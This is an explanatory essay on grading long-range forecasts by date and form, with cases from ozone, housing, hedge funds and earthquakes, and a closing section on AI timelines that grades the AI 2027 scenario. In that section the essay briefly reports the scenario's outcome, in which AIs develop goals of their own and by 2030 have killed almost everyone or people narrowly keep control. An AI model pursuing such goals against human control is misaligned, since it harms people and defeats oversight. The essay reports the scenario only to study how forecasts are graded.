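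With these scores, a forecaster can't expect to gain by misstating her beliefs about the period up to *τ*. Her forecasts for later years don't affect the score. C's excellent mark at year 5 therefore covers only her first five years, not her 70% for "later or never". The method also handles forecasts that give some probability to "never", because "never" and "later" look the same up to the evaluation date.

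Taggart and colleagues show that scoring only the events that have already happened can favor a biased forecaster. They simulated 10,000 products that fail after some months, along with forecasters who knew different amounts about them. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those were scored, the best forecaster, who knew the most and used it correctly, averaged 0.32, while a rival with the same information who always expected failures too early averaged 0.24 (lower is better). With the threshold-weighted CRPS at six months, which includes the products still working, the best forecaster averaged 0.23 and the rival 0.28.

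The evaluation date could still change the ranking of two flawed forecasters. One knew a lot but always expected failures too late, and the other knew less but had no bias. The biased forecaster scored better at six months (0.38 against 0.44, where lower is better) but slightly worse at twelve (0.94 against 0.92). Both rankings are valid. The six-month score measures how useful the forecasts are to people whose decisions depend on the first six months, such as an engineer who will replace any part likely to fail by then.

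Many forecasters give a single date instead of a distribution, and it matters what that date means. It could be the median (the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened) or another quantile, such as the date by which the event has a 90% chance of having happened. Taggart and colleagues prove that judges can score quantiles properly before the event happens, but that no valid score of this kind exists for the mean (the average of the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities).

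A small example shows why. Suppose two forecasters both spread 80% evenly over the first five years. One puts the other 20% at year 12, and the other puts it at year 20. Their mean dates are

$$0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 12 = 4.4 \qquad 0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 20 = 6.0$$

The two forecasters agree about everything up to year 10, so nothing that happens by then can favour one over the other. Any score calculated at year 10 that makes a mean of 4.4 years the uniquely best answer for one must also make it the best answer for the other, whose mean is different. Medians avoid this problem because both are a little over three years. A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" also has no finite mean date. This makes a headline such as "experts expect this in 2040 on average" hard to grade, unlike "half by 2040".

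These results assume that the evaluation date is fixed and the same for everyone. They don't cover cases where a judge picks a convenient date, or where a forecast about a bridge can't be fully tested because the city repairs the beams in year two. Cities tend to repair the bridges closest to failing, so leaving out the repaired ones would make engineers' warnings look exaggerated.

Within those limits, the method works on real data. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood-forecasting systems at eight places on an Australian river system, using forecasts from 665 times. In more than 81% of cases, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within seven days. They could still show that one system was better at predicting when the river would reach that level, with an average score of 3.3 hours against the other's 3.7.

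Political forecasters have applied the same idea over decades. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of the probability that slow changes would occur within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Because the forecasts covered several horizons, researchers could grade some of them after five years instead of waiting 25.

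### When the forecaster spoke

When Dean Baker warned of a housing bust in August 2002, he had much less evidence than anyone who gave the same warning in 2006. An ordinary average of Brier scores ignores this difference. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that forecasters can improve their averages by waiting for better information. They propose a time-weighted Brier score. When they tested it on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, it changed conclusions about who had the most foresight.

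Schuler and colleagues give errors more weight as time goes on, which may surprise anyone who wants to reward early warnings. They reason that forecasting gets easier, so late errors are less excusable, and that someone who is right at first and wrong later was probably lucky. This weighting makes sense for people who update their forecasts while a question is open, but it is less useful for a warning published once. Judges can more simply compare that warning with other forecasts from the same month.

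Metaculus leaves each forecast standing until its author replaces it and averages the scores over the whole planned life of the question, even if an event ends the question early. Averaging only over the time before the question ended could reward exaggerated forecasts. In the site's example, Alex has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Under the shorter average, that forecast would score 36 points on average, but forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would score 68. If Alex were fired this week, the question would end at once and the 99% forecast would determine the whole score. If Alex kept the job, that forecast would count for only one week in 52.

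Metaculus therefore averages scores over the full planned period and, if a question ends early, counts the remaining time as zero. An honest forecaster then earns 56 points, while one who uses the trick earns 48. The same trick would work for someone who predicted an imminent crash every January if scoring stopped whenever a crash came.

### Marks for form

Form is harder to score than timing because it has no natural scale. Timing errors can be measured in years, but there is no such unit for the difference between a slight thinning of ozone over the whole world and a hole over Antarctica. Forecasters can still turn much of a forecast's form into questions with definite answers.

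Conditional questions separate the form from the event. "If house prices fall by a fifth, will there be a run on the banks within two years?" counts only if prices fall, and is void otherwise. The log score suits this well because it splits exactly. Take the forecaster who gave a 90% chance to a fall in prices and, if they fell, a 60% chance to a run. If both happen, her penalty is

$$-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6 = 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62$$

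which is the same as the penalty for giving 54% to the whole story. If prices fall without a run, she still pays only 0.11 for the fall and pays 0.92 for the run. If prices don't fall, she pays 2.30 and the question about the run is void. Judges can see which part of the forecast went wrong, and she gains nothing by combining the parts or separating them.

Scoring a list of features fixed in advance covers more of the form. For ozone in 1984, the list could have included the height, latitudes, season and speed of the largest loss. A modeller who gave only 1% to a loss centred below 25 km would have had a log penalty of 4.6 on that question. Owens notes that such lists depend on knowing beforehand which features matter and recognising them each time, which is easier for solar wind than for a financial crisis. Each question should therefore include "something else" as an answer with its own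 probability, so that a forecaster has to state how confident she is that her list is complete.

*Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) describes a forecasting contest that scored size, timing and form separately. For size, the organisers measured the percentage error in each day's forecast peak demand. For timing, they counted the hours between the forecast peak and the real one. For form, they divided each day's forecast by its own peak and the actual demand by the actual peak, then added up the differences over the five hours around the real peak. Because of the division, a forecaster who got the size wrong could still score well on form.

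Judges can learn more from the earlier example by using the same approach. They can first ask whether the event came within twenty years and, if it did, how good each forecast of the date was.

| | Within 20 years? (Brier score) | When, given that it comes? (CRPS, in years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 3.33 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.49 | 2.47 |

C's overall score was much worse than A's, but her conditional forecast of the date was better. A single score doesn't distinguish C's mistake, doubting that the event would come, from A's, expecting it too soon.

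Forecasters also need to answer a separate question about a measurement that tests the proposed cause. For ozone, they could have given probabilities for the amount of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica.

Adding the marks together is risky. In this invented comparison, an economist identifies the right cause but expects the event too early, while a chart-reader gets the date right for the wrong reason. All the marks are Brier scores.

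| | Economist | Chart-reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Direction | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Date | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Form | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average with half the weight on the date | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Each forecaster wins under some reasonable-sounding set of weights, so whoever sets the weights after the event can choose the winner. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is itself proper, which remains true with fixed positive weights but not with weights that depend on the outcome. It is usually better to publish the marks separately and add them only for someone who has said in advance what she needs the forecast for. An investor with a loan to repay, for example, might reasonably put most of the weight on the date.

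### Judging people only on disasters

After the 2008 crisis, newspapers looked for the people who had predicted it, which is a bad way to rank forecasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if people evaluate forecasts only after catastrophes, a forecaster does well by always predicting one.

In their simulation, each outcome has a predictable part and a random part. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and states it. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5 times the outcomes' standard deviation to it.

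| Average error | All 10,000 outcomes | Outcomes above 1.64, about the top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist does far worse overall but better on the largest outcomes. Outcomes are usually that large because the random part, which nobody could have predicted, happened to be high, so a forecast that is always too high will often be closer.

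The same thing happens with yes-or-no forecasts. A recession starts in about 14% of years. Someone who says every year that a recession is certain has an average Brier score of 0.86, while someone who always says 14% averages 0.12. But in the years when a recession does start, the first forecaster scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.74, so scoring only those years rewards people who always predict a recession. Bezemer's list of people who saw the financial crisis coming has this weakness.

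The dilemma can also harm people who didn't raise an alarm. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In 2012, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning. Italy's supreme court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015. Judging them only by that earthquake ignores the times when no major earthquake followed similar tremors and a warning would have been wrong.

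Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A judge can collect every case in which a forecaster gave a crash at least a 70% chance and count how often one followed. A judge who cares mainly about disasters can use a weighted proper score, after deciding in advance which outcomes count as disasters. The score grades forecasts of those outcomes in detail. Ordinary outcomes count only through the probability the forecaster gave to there being no disaster, so the score still penalizes constant alarm in every quiet year.

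### Ten years of annual outlooks

Every December, banks and risk consultants publish outlooks for the coming year. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026), an opinion piece in *Fortune*, reports grades for 135 of them from fifteen institutions, including Morgan Stanley, Citi, Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund. Mouynes used a public rubric, and a second researcher scored every outlook independently. Only 16% of the outlooks, about 22, named the event that later moved markets, and only three calls described how it would reach an investor's portfolio.

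The difference between 22 and three suggests that market forecasters, like the ozone chemists, find the pathway much harder to predict than the general danger. Mouynes's collection of forecasts is large and useful, and she did not choose the outlooks because they had been right. She also fairly complains that most outlooks give neither probabilities nor deadlines, so a forecast like "AI is a risk" can never be wrong.

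The 16% is hard to interpret. The outlooks cover only about ten years, and if the year's big event was a surprise, all the institutions probably missed it together, so there are closer to ten independent tests than 135. Somebody also had to decide afterwards which event had moved markets, and the article doesn't explain how. Nor does it compare the result with a simple baseline, such as repeating last year's list of risks. Naming an event also isn't a proper score, because an outlook that lists fifty risks is more likely to include the right one than one that lists five. Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she has an interest in the failure of its larger competitors.

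She also writes that the banks' year-end targets for the S&P 500 did worse than a coin flip. The article supports this with two years. In 2022 the banks expected gains and shares fell 19%, and in 2023 they were too pessimistic and shares rose 24%. Two years are too few to tell bad forecasting from bad luck.

Mouynes gives a better example of a lucky prophet in Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online for predicting a war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. She says he has made hundreds of predictions, most of them unresolved or wrong. Without the full list, nobody can tell whether the famous prediction shows skill.

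Her claim that nobody has kept score is too strong. The risk consultancy Stratfor grades its own forecasts every year, most recently in *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026), though a firm that grades itself can be generous. Outsiders who try to score forecasts often can't. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) was cautiously optimistic about intelligence forecasters' skill, but a large proportion of the forecasts were worded too imprecisely to score.

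### How to record a forecast

Vague language is much easier to avoid when making a forecast than to fix afterward. A forecaster who reasons from a mechanism can fit everything a judge needs on one page. The right-hand column shows what the engineer who found salt water corroding a bridge might write. The dates come from the original example, and the other details are invented.

| What to record | The engineer's entry |
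| --- | --- |
| The cause, and a measurement that could show it is wrong | Salt water is corroding the main beams. 85% that drilling in year 3 finds at least a tenth of the steel gone |
| The event, and who decides whether it has happened | The east span closes to lorries because of weakness, according to the city's public notices |
| Cumulative probabilities for fixed dates | 40% by year 5, 75% by year 10, 90% by year 20, and 10% for later or never |
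| Conditions | Nobody repairs or replaces the beams. If somebody does, the forecast is void, and the record says so |
| Form, if the event happens | 70% that the span sags first, 20% that a beam snaps without warning, 10% something else |
| A simple forecast for comparison | How often spans of this age and type have closed in the past |
| Scores and evaluation dates | CRPS for the date at years 5, 10 and 20. Log score for the cause and the form. No total |
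| Revisions | Each new forecast has its own date, and the old one stays on the record with its score |

Somebody other than the engineer should grade the forecasts. The engineer should keep every forecast in one public list, including the ones for bridges that turned out to be sound, so that the average score covers all of them.

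## What an early warning is worth to someone who must act

A forecast can score well and still be useless to someone who has to act. Baker's 2002 warning about house prices was little help to a family deciding whether to buy that August, because prices in dollars hardly fell below their 2002 level afterwards. A bank regulator could have used the same warning to demand larger deposits from borrowers, years before lenders made the worst loans.

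### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple model of such decisions. Protection costs *C*, and it prevents a loss *L* if bad weather comes. If the probability of bad weather is *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average, so it pays to protect when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who spend an hour chasing a wolf lose about $60 worth of work, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he does, up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false.

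The rule also means that a more accurate forecast can be less useful. If the chance of a wolf is 60% and the boy says 30%, he is badly wrong, but the villagers should come at either probability. If the chance is 12% and he says 8%, he is nearly right, but the villagers stay at home when they should have come.

The rule minimises average cost, which isn't enough for someone whom a single loss would ruin. Stephenson (2025) addresses this problem in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

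### When nobody knows the date

The basic rule covers one decision about one occasion. If the date is unknown, people have to keep paying for protection until the event comes, so they should compare the hazard rate with the yearly cost:

$$\text{hazard} > \frac{\text{cost of protection per year}}{\text{loss avoided}}$$

An informed trader can use the same comparison to decide when to leave a bubble. Her yearly cost of protection is the gain she gives up by selling.

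Suppose a bet on falling prices costs 8% of an investor's money a year and pays 30% when the fall comes. After 3.75 years she has paid more than she can win. If each year has a 20% chance of the fall, the chance of waiting longer than that is

$$0.8^{\,3.75} \approx 0.43$$

So an investor who is right about both the mechanism and the odds still loses money 43% of the time. She also loses on average, because the mean wait is about four and a half years, which costs her 36% to win 30%. The bet breaks even on average only if the hazard is at least 8/30, or 0.27 a year, and a 20% yearly chance is a hazard of only 0.22.

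Now compare a precaution that costs 1% a year and prevents a loss of 30%.

| | Bet at 8% a year | Precaution at 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks even if the fall comes within | 3.75 years | 30 years |
| Chance that the fall comes too late | 43% | About 0.1% |
| Average gain if the date is unknown | −6% | +26% |
| Gain if the investor knows the year and pays only then | +22% | +29% |

Knowing the year improves the result of the bet by 28 points but the result of the precaution by less than four. The precaution is worth taking at any hazard above 1/30, so a rough idea of the hazard is usually enough to decide whether to take it.

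These figures assume that the mechanism is real. If someone gives it a 50% chance of being real, and expects no fall if it isn't, the precaution is still worth buying at first. But each quiet year should lower that probability, and after the eighth the precaution no longer justifies its cost. It is reasonable to drop it then, even if the fall comes in year nine.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

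The investor Howard Marks, quoted by CFA Institute, repeats an adage of his business that "being too far ahead of your time is indistinguishable from being wrong". In the late 1990s, professional investors acted as if they believed this. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined quarterly filings from 53 hedge fund managers and found that, on the whole, they invested heavily in overpriced technology shares instead of betting against them. When the Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in the most highly priced technology stocks, which made up 21% of the market.

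The filings don't show bets on falling prices, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also estimated the funds' exposure from their returns and found that such bets did not cancel out the holdings. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) likewise found that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional investors in technology.

The managers tended to reduce their holdings of a share before its price collapsed, and a portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. This suggests that they knew there was a bubble, although 12 quarters of data can't rule out luck.

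In spring 1999, Soros Fund Management, one of the largest fund managers, acted on a forecast that the internet boom was ending. Its chief investment officer soon admitted that this was too early. The firm then changed course and raised technology's share of its portfolio from under 20% to about 60% in the third quarter. The most highly priced technology stocks nearly doubled over the next five months, and clients put more money into the firm's Quantum Fund.

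Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate that his Jaguar Fund had a modest net bet against technology. In the last quarter of 1999, clients withdrew about 25% of the fund's assets, even though Tiger had just doubled the notice period for withdrawals to six months. In March 2000, just as technology prices began to fall, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund.

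He was right about the direction and ran out of time by a few weeks. But Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete withdrawal records for only these two of the five largest managers, and clients may have had other reasons to leave Tiger. Funds that specialise in betting on falls timed their bets better. They began to bet against technology shares only after July 1999 and had large positions by the peak.

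Few investors can afford to hold such bets all the time. Fortune (2016) reports investors' estimates that a dollar put into one short-selling fund in 2009 had shrunk to about 38 cents, a loss of roughly 13% a year.

### Michael Burry's two years

Michael Burry, who ran the fund Scion Capital, found a much cheaper way to bet against American mortgages. He bought credit default swaps, which insure bonds. The buyer pays a yearly premium and collects if the bonds lose money. Scion made its first trades in early June 2005 and eventually insured about $1.8 billion of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit).

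In his lecture *Missteps to Mayhem*, Burry (2011) recalled expecting the crisis to start no later than 2007, because the low introductory interest rates on most of these loans would have expired by then. He was speaking after the event, but Scion Capital's *2006 Third Quarter Letter* (2006) supports his account. It told clients that the bet should pay off during 2007 and that he had never expected it to work within a year.

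Distressed Debt Investing's *Wisdom from Seth Klarman part 6* (2009) puts the cost of similar protection at 1.5% to 3% of the insured amount a year. At those rates Burry would have paid $27 million to $54 million a year, and his premiums would have taken more than 30 years to add up to the full amount insured. By the cost-loss rule, his position was closer to the cheap precaution than to the 8% bet. Investors who sold borrowed shares instead had no cap on their losses. An analyst at Balestra Capital, which had bet against housing shares since the summer of 2005, said "we just kept getting burnt" (Euromoney, *Balestra's bearishness pays off in the long run*).

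Burry still nearly had to give up. He had to report the value of his contracts at current prices, and the Wall Street dealers who had sold them to him set those prices. In the first nine months of 2006, his main fund lost 17.36% while the S&P 500 returned 8.53%. Credit default swaps, including some on companies' debts, accounted for almost all the loss.

The mortgages were already going bad. Each bond had a cushion, the losses its mortgage pool had to take before Burry's contracts began to pay. By the end of September 2006, loans at least 60 days late or in worse trouble came to 1.15 to 1.47 times that cushion. Burry put recent losses on bad loans at 30% to 45%. If all the troubled loans had failed at those rates, they would have used up between a third and two-thirds of the cushion, and most of the interest rate rises were still to come.

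After looking at the fund's returns, many of Burry's clients demanded their money back, and some threatened to sue. He moved the mortgage contracts into a "side pocket", a separate account from which clients could not withdraw, and considered closing the fund that December. To raise cash, he sold billions of dollars' worth of his insurance on companies' debts, much of it for less than a tenth of a cent per dollar insured. *Every Cloud* (2007), a blog post, quotes a later letter in which he wrote that some clients very close to him had "capitulated at the very bottom".

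Prices began to move in his favor in late June 2007. MarketWatch's *Scion Capital Shuts Asian Funds to Focus on U.S* reports that his main funds returned more than 130% that year after fees. A client who stayed through both years had about $1.90 for each dollar invested at the start.

Burry was on schedule by his own forecast, but he looked wrong because clients judged him by market prices that didn't yet reflect the unpaid mortgages. Marks's adage fairly describes what those clients could see in their statements, but anyone who read the loan records could tell a slow success from a failure. Burry is famous because he won, and investors who made equally careful bets and ran out of money are harder to find.

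Some funds bought so much of the same insurance that it became expensive for their clients. A sales presentation by Corriente Capital Management described the yearly cost as small relative to the bonds insured, but gave a target of ten times "notional exposure". If that meant insuring $10 of bonds for each dollar invested, a 2% premium would have cost a client 20% of the original investment every year, and the crash would have had to come within five years, before the money ran out.

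Ren (2025) reports in *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* that Burry decided in November 2025 to return outside investors' money. His firm had recently bought options that pay if shares in Nvidia or Palantir fall. He still needed the shares to fall before the options expired, but without outside clients, nobody else could force him to sell early.

### Actions that don't need a date

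Some precautions work no matter when the event comes. Seismologists can't say when a large earthquake will hit a city, so many building codes are based on a level of shaking that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The owner pays for the extra strength once, during construction. A bank that funds more of its lending with shareholders' money can absorb a fall in house prices whether it comes in 2004 or 2009.

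| Action | Cost of waiting | How much the date matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evacuating a coast | Lost work and income every day | The storm must come within days |
| Betting on a fall in prices | Premiums or losses every year, and clients' patience | The fall must come within a few years |
| Holding more bank capital | Somewhat dearer loans every year | Little, if the hazard is high enough |
| Making a new building stronger | None after construction | The earthquake must come during the building's life |

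How well these precautions work still depends on the form the harm takes. Extra capital would have covered more of the banks' mortgage losses in 2008, but it might not have stopped frightened lenders from refusing to renew short-term loans. Removing the cause avoids much of this problem, so the Montreal Protocol could protect ozone at every height and latitude without a forecast of where the loss would be worst.

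Form also determines whether it is safe to wait for clearer signs. A city can inspect a corroded bridge every month and close it when it starts to sag. This avoids years of unnecessary closure if the beams sag before they break, but it fails if one snaps without warning.

### What long precautions and false alarms cost

Even a cheap precaution becomes expensive if people keep it for decades. Paying 1% a year for 30 years uses up the whole 30% that the precaution was meant to save, and if the money could have earned 4% a year, the cost reaches that amount in only 20 years. There are also many plausible dangers, and a government that spent 1% of its budget on each of 30 unrelated warnings would spend 30% of it every year. It has to estimate a hazard for each one, and a forecaster who offers only a plausible cause hasn't given it enough information to do so.

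Repeated warnings have another cost if people stop listening. Roulston and Smith add this to the cost-loss model by assuming that people respond less often to a forecaster who warns at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who act on a warning equals the lowest probability, *w*, at which the forecaster issues one. If protection costs almost nothing, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to

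$$w\,(1 - w^2)$$

The benefit depends on the share of people who act and the share of events that come with a warning. It is greatest when the warning threshold, *w*, is about 58%. Under the ordinary rule, the forecaster would warn at almost any chance of the event. The British Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, but the match may be a coincidence, since Roulston and Smith chose the link between warnings and response for its simplicity.

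Raising the threshold does not always help much. Roulston and Smith found that it reduced expected costs by less than 5% when events were rare and people strongly disliked false alarms. Such people act only on near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can hardly ever make about rare events.

Evidence from real warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other differences between tornadoes and places, but this kind of comparison can't rule them all out. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier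 false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated later.

In an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads with advice from a computer program. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost made them follow it more often and decide better. This supports Roulston and Smith's recommendation that forecasters publish probabilities and let users apply their own cost-loss ratios. People who know that a warning means a 20% chance of an event should expect four out of five such warnings to be followed by no event.

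## What the distinction implies for arguments about AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all the work of its developers. Those who expect this soon usually point to three causes. Companies use more computing power each year, researchers find better algorithms, and AI does a growing share of the research, so each generation helps build the next one faster. Someone can accept all three and still be unsure when the milestone will be reached, and even less sure what would follow.

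*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a scenario detailed enough to be unusually easy to grade. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, wrote in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 story reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

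| Claim | In *AI 2027* |
| --- | --- |
| Cause | More computing power and better algorithms improve AI, and AI that can write code speeds up AI research |
| Direction | AI becomes more capable and research gets faster |
| Size | Enough to go from automated coding to superintelligence, far better than any human at every mental task, in about a year |
| Date | Automated coding in early 2027, superintelligence by the end of that year |
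| Form | One American company leads, China steals its model, and the AIs develop goals of their own. By 2030 they have killed almost everyone, or people have narrowly kept control |
| Conditions | Nobody slows development much |

The title of *AI 2027* gave many readers the wrong idea of the date. Its authors' modal (single most likely) year was 2027, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

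The authors were much less confident about the form. In AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had given perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. He also explained why the likeliest event for each month would make a bad scenario. If something dramatic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the likeliest version of any month leaves it out. But over two years the chance of at least one such event is

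$$1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 0.52$$

so the likeliest months add up to an unlikely two years. It would therefore be unfair to count each wrong detail as a failed forecast.

### From the mechanism to a date

To get a date, the forecasters needed a measure of progress and a threshold. For the measure, they used the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of programming task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In the interview, Lifland and his host put it at about 14 hours, up from around two hours a year earlier. The forecasters extended this trend to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding, then estimated how much longer the later milestones would take.

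The date depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. Lifland thinks they must eventually, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it. The horizon becomes infinite after

$$T = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

months. If *d* is five months and *r* is 0.95, the first four doublings take 18.5 months and the horizon becomes infinite after 100. If *r* is 0.9, the first four take 17.2 months, but the horizon becomes infinite after only 50. Someone who had watched four doublings could hardly tell these cases apart, yet they put the event four years apart. (The authors' model counts growth in computing power and algorithms instead of months, but the difficulty is the same.) Lifland acknowledged that his belief in an eventual speed-up depends little on past data.

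In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected that modelling that only looked rigorous had given authority to a compelling story. Lifland accepted some of the specific points and corrected the model, but he did not accept that such forecasts have little value. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The dispute was about the date, so someone could accept everything titotal found and still believe that AI will speed up AI research.

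Even people who share a model can disagree by more than a year. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates to two estimates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5, which moved the date by 4 months. They also disagreed about how long a time horizon full automation of coding requires, which moved it by another 14 months.

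By August 2026 the group had a measure with a clearer threshold. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace all human programmers. These give

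$$T = 5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic imply, the same formula gives November 2027.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model, an older forecast based largely on computing power, missed in the other direction. It compared the computing power needed to train AI with quantities from biology. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the model's median date for AGI was 2053, and that a 2023 version that included AI improving itself gave 2043. Both dates now look too late. The same belief about computing power has therefore supported dates 25 years apart.

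### Grading by pace

The AI Futures Project's grading method is to write a detailed scenario, check later whether events are following it and how fast, and move the remaining dates accordingly. It measures speed with a pace ratio, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, so the ratio on this measure alone was about a third.

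The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) combined such measures in February and arrived at about 65%. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI against a forecast of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, were far behind. The scenario has them going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. To convert the ratio into dates, one can stretch the whole scenario from its starting point:

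$$\text{new date} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{months from April 2025 to the event in the scenario}}{\text{pace ratio}}$$

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to July 2029. This matches the authors' own conversion.

| Graded in | Pace ratio | The authors' conversion |
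| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | About 65% | Takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as they expect |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% | All coding automated by mid-2027 at a ratio of 75%, or by early 2028 at 60% |

The single figure depends on some choices. The authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Under the formula, the takeoff would start in April 2028 at 58% and in May 2027 at 84%. For time horizons, the ratio was 1.04 against a corrected version of the 2025 model and 0.66 against the graph the authors had originally shared, which contained an error. The second comparison is fairer because readers in 2025 had only the faulty graph.

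The August calculation also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 figures for computing power, where it had mostly kept pace. These changes probably pushed the ratio in opposite directions, but they make the two grades harder to compare. Fixing the predictions and weights in April 2025 would have avoided this.

### When AI began to speed up research

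In both grades, the measure closest to the mechanism, how much AI speeds up AI research, was far behind the scenario. The authors had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025. They published before METR reported an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The AI Futures Project said the overestimate arguably made the February grade too harsh, because the speed-up had grown a lot during 2025, but from a lower level than they had assumed.

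Then, on 5 November 2026, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If the contributions multiply, AI's share of a twofold speed-up is

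$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

which is the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use. They calculate that it puts AI's effect on research five months *ahead* of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

This is good evidence that the mechanism operates. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data and looked at the causes of progress as well as its pace. But another cause may explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, agrees that faster growth in computing power for training explains little of it, but suspects that computing power for experiments explains more. If AI caused only half the acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration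 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle this.

The finding also exposes a weakness in using the pace ratio to stretch the calendar by a constant factor, which assumes that reality stays behind by the same proportion. *AI 2027* describes a process that speeds itself up, so if that mechanism is real, a ratio measured early on will probably be a poor guide to the later part of the scenario.

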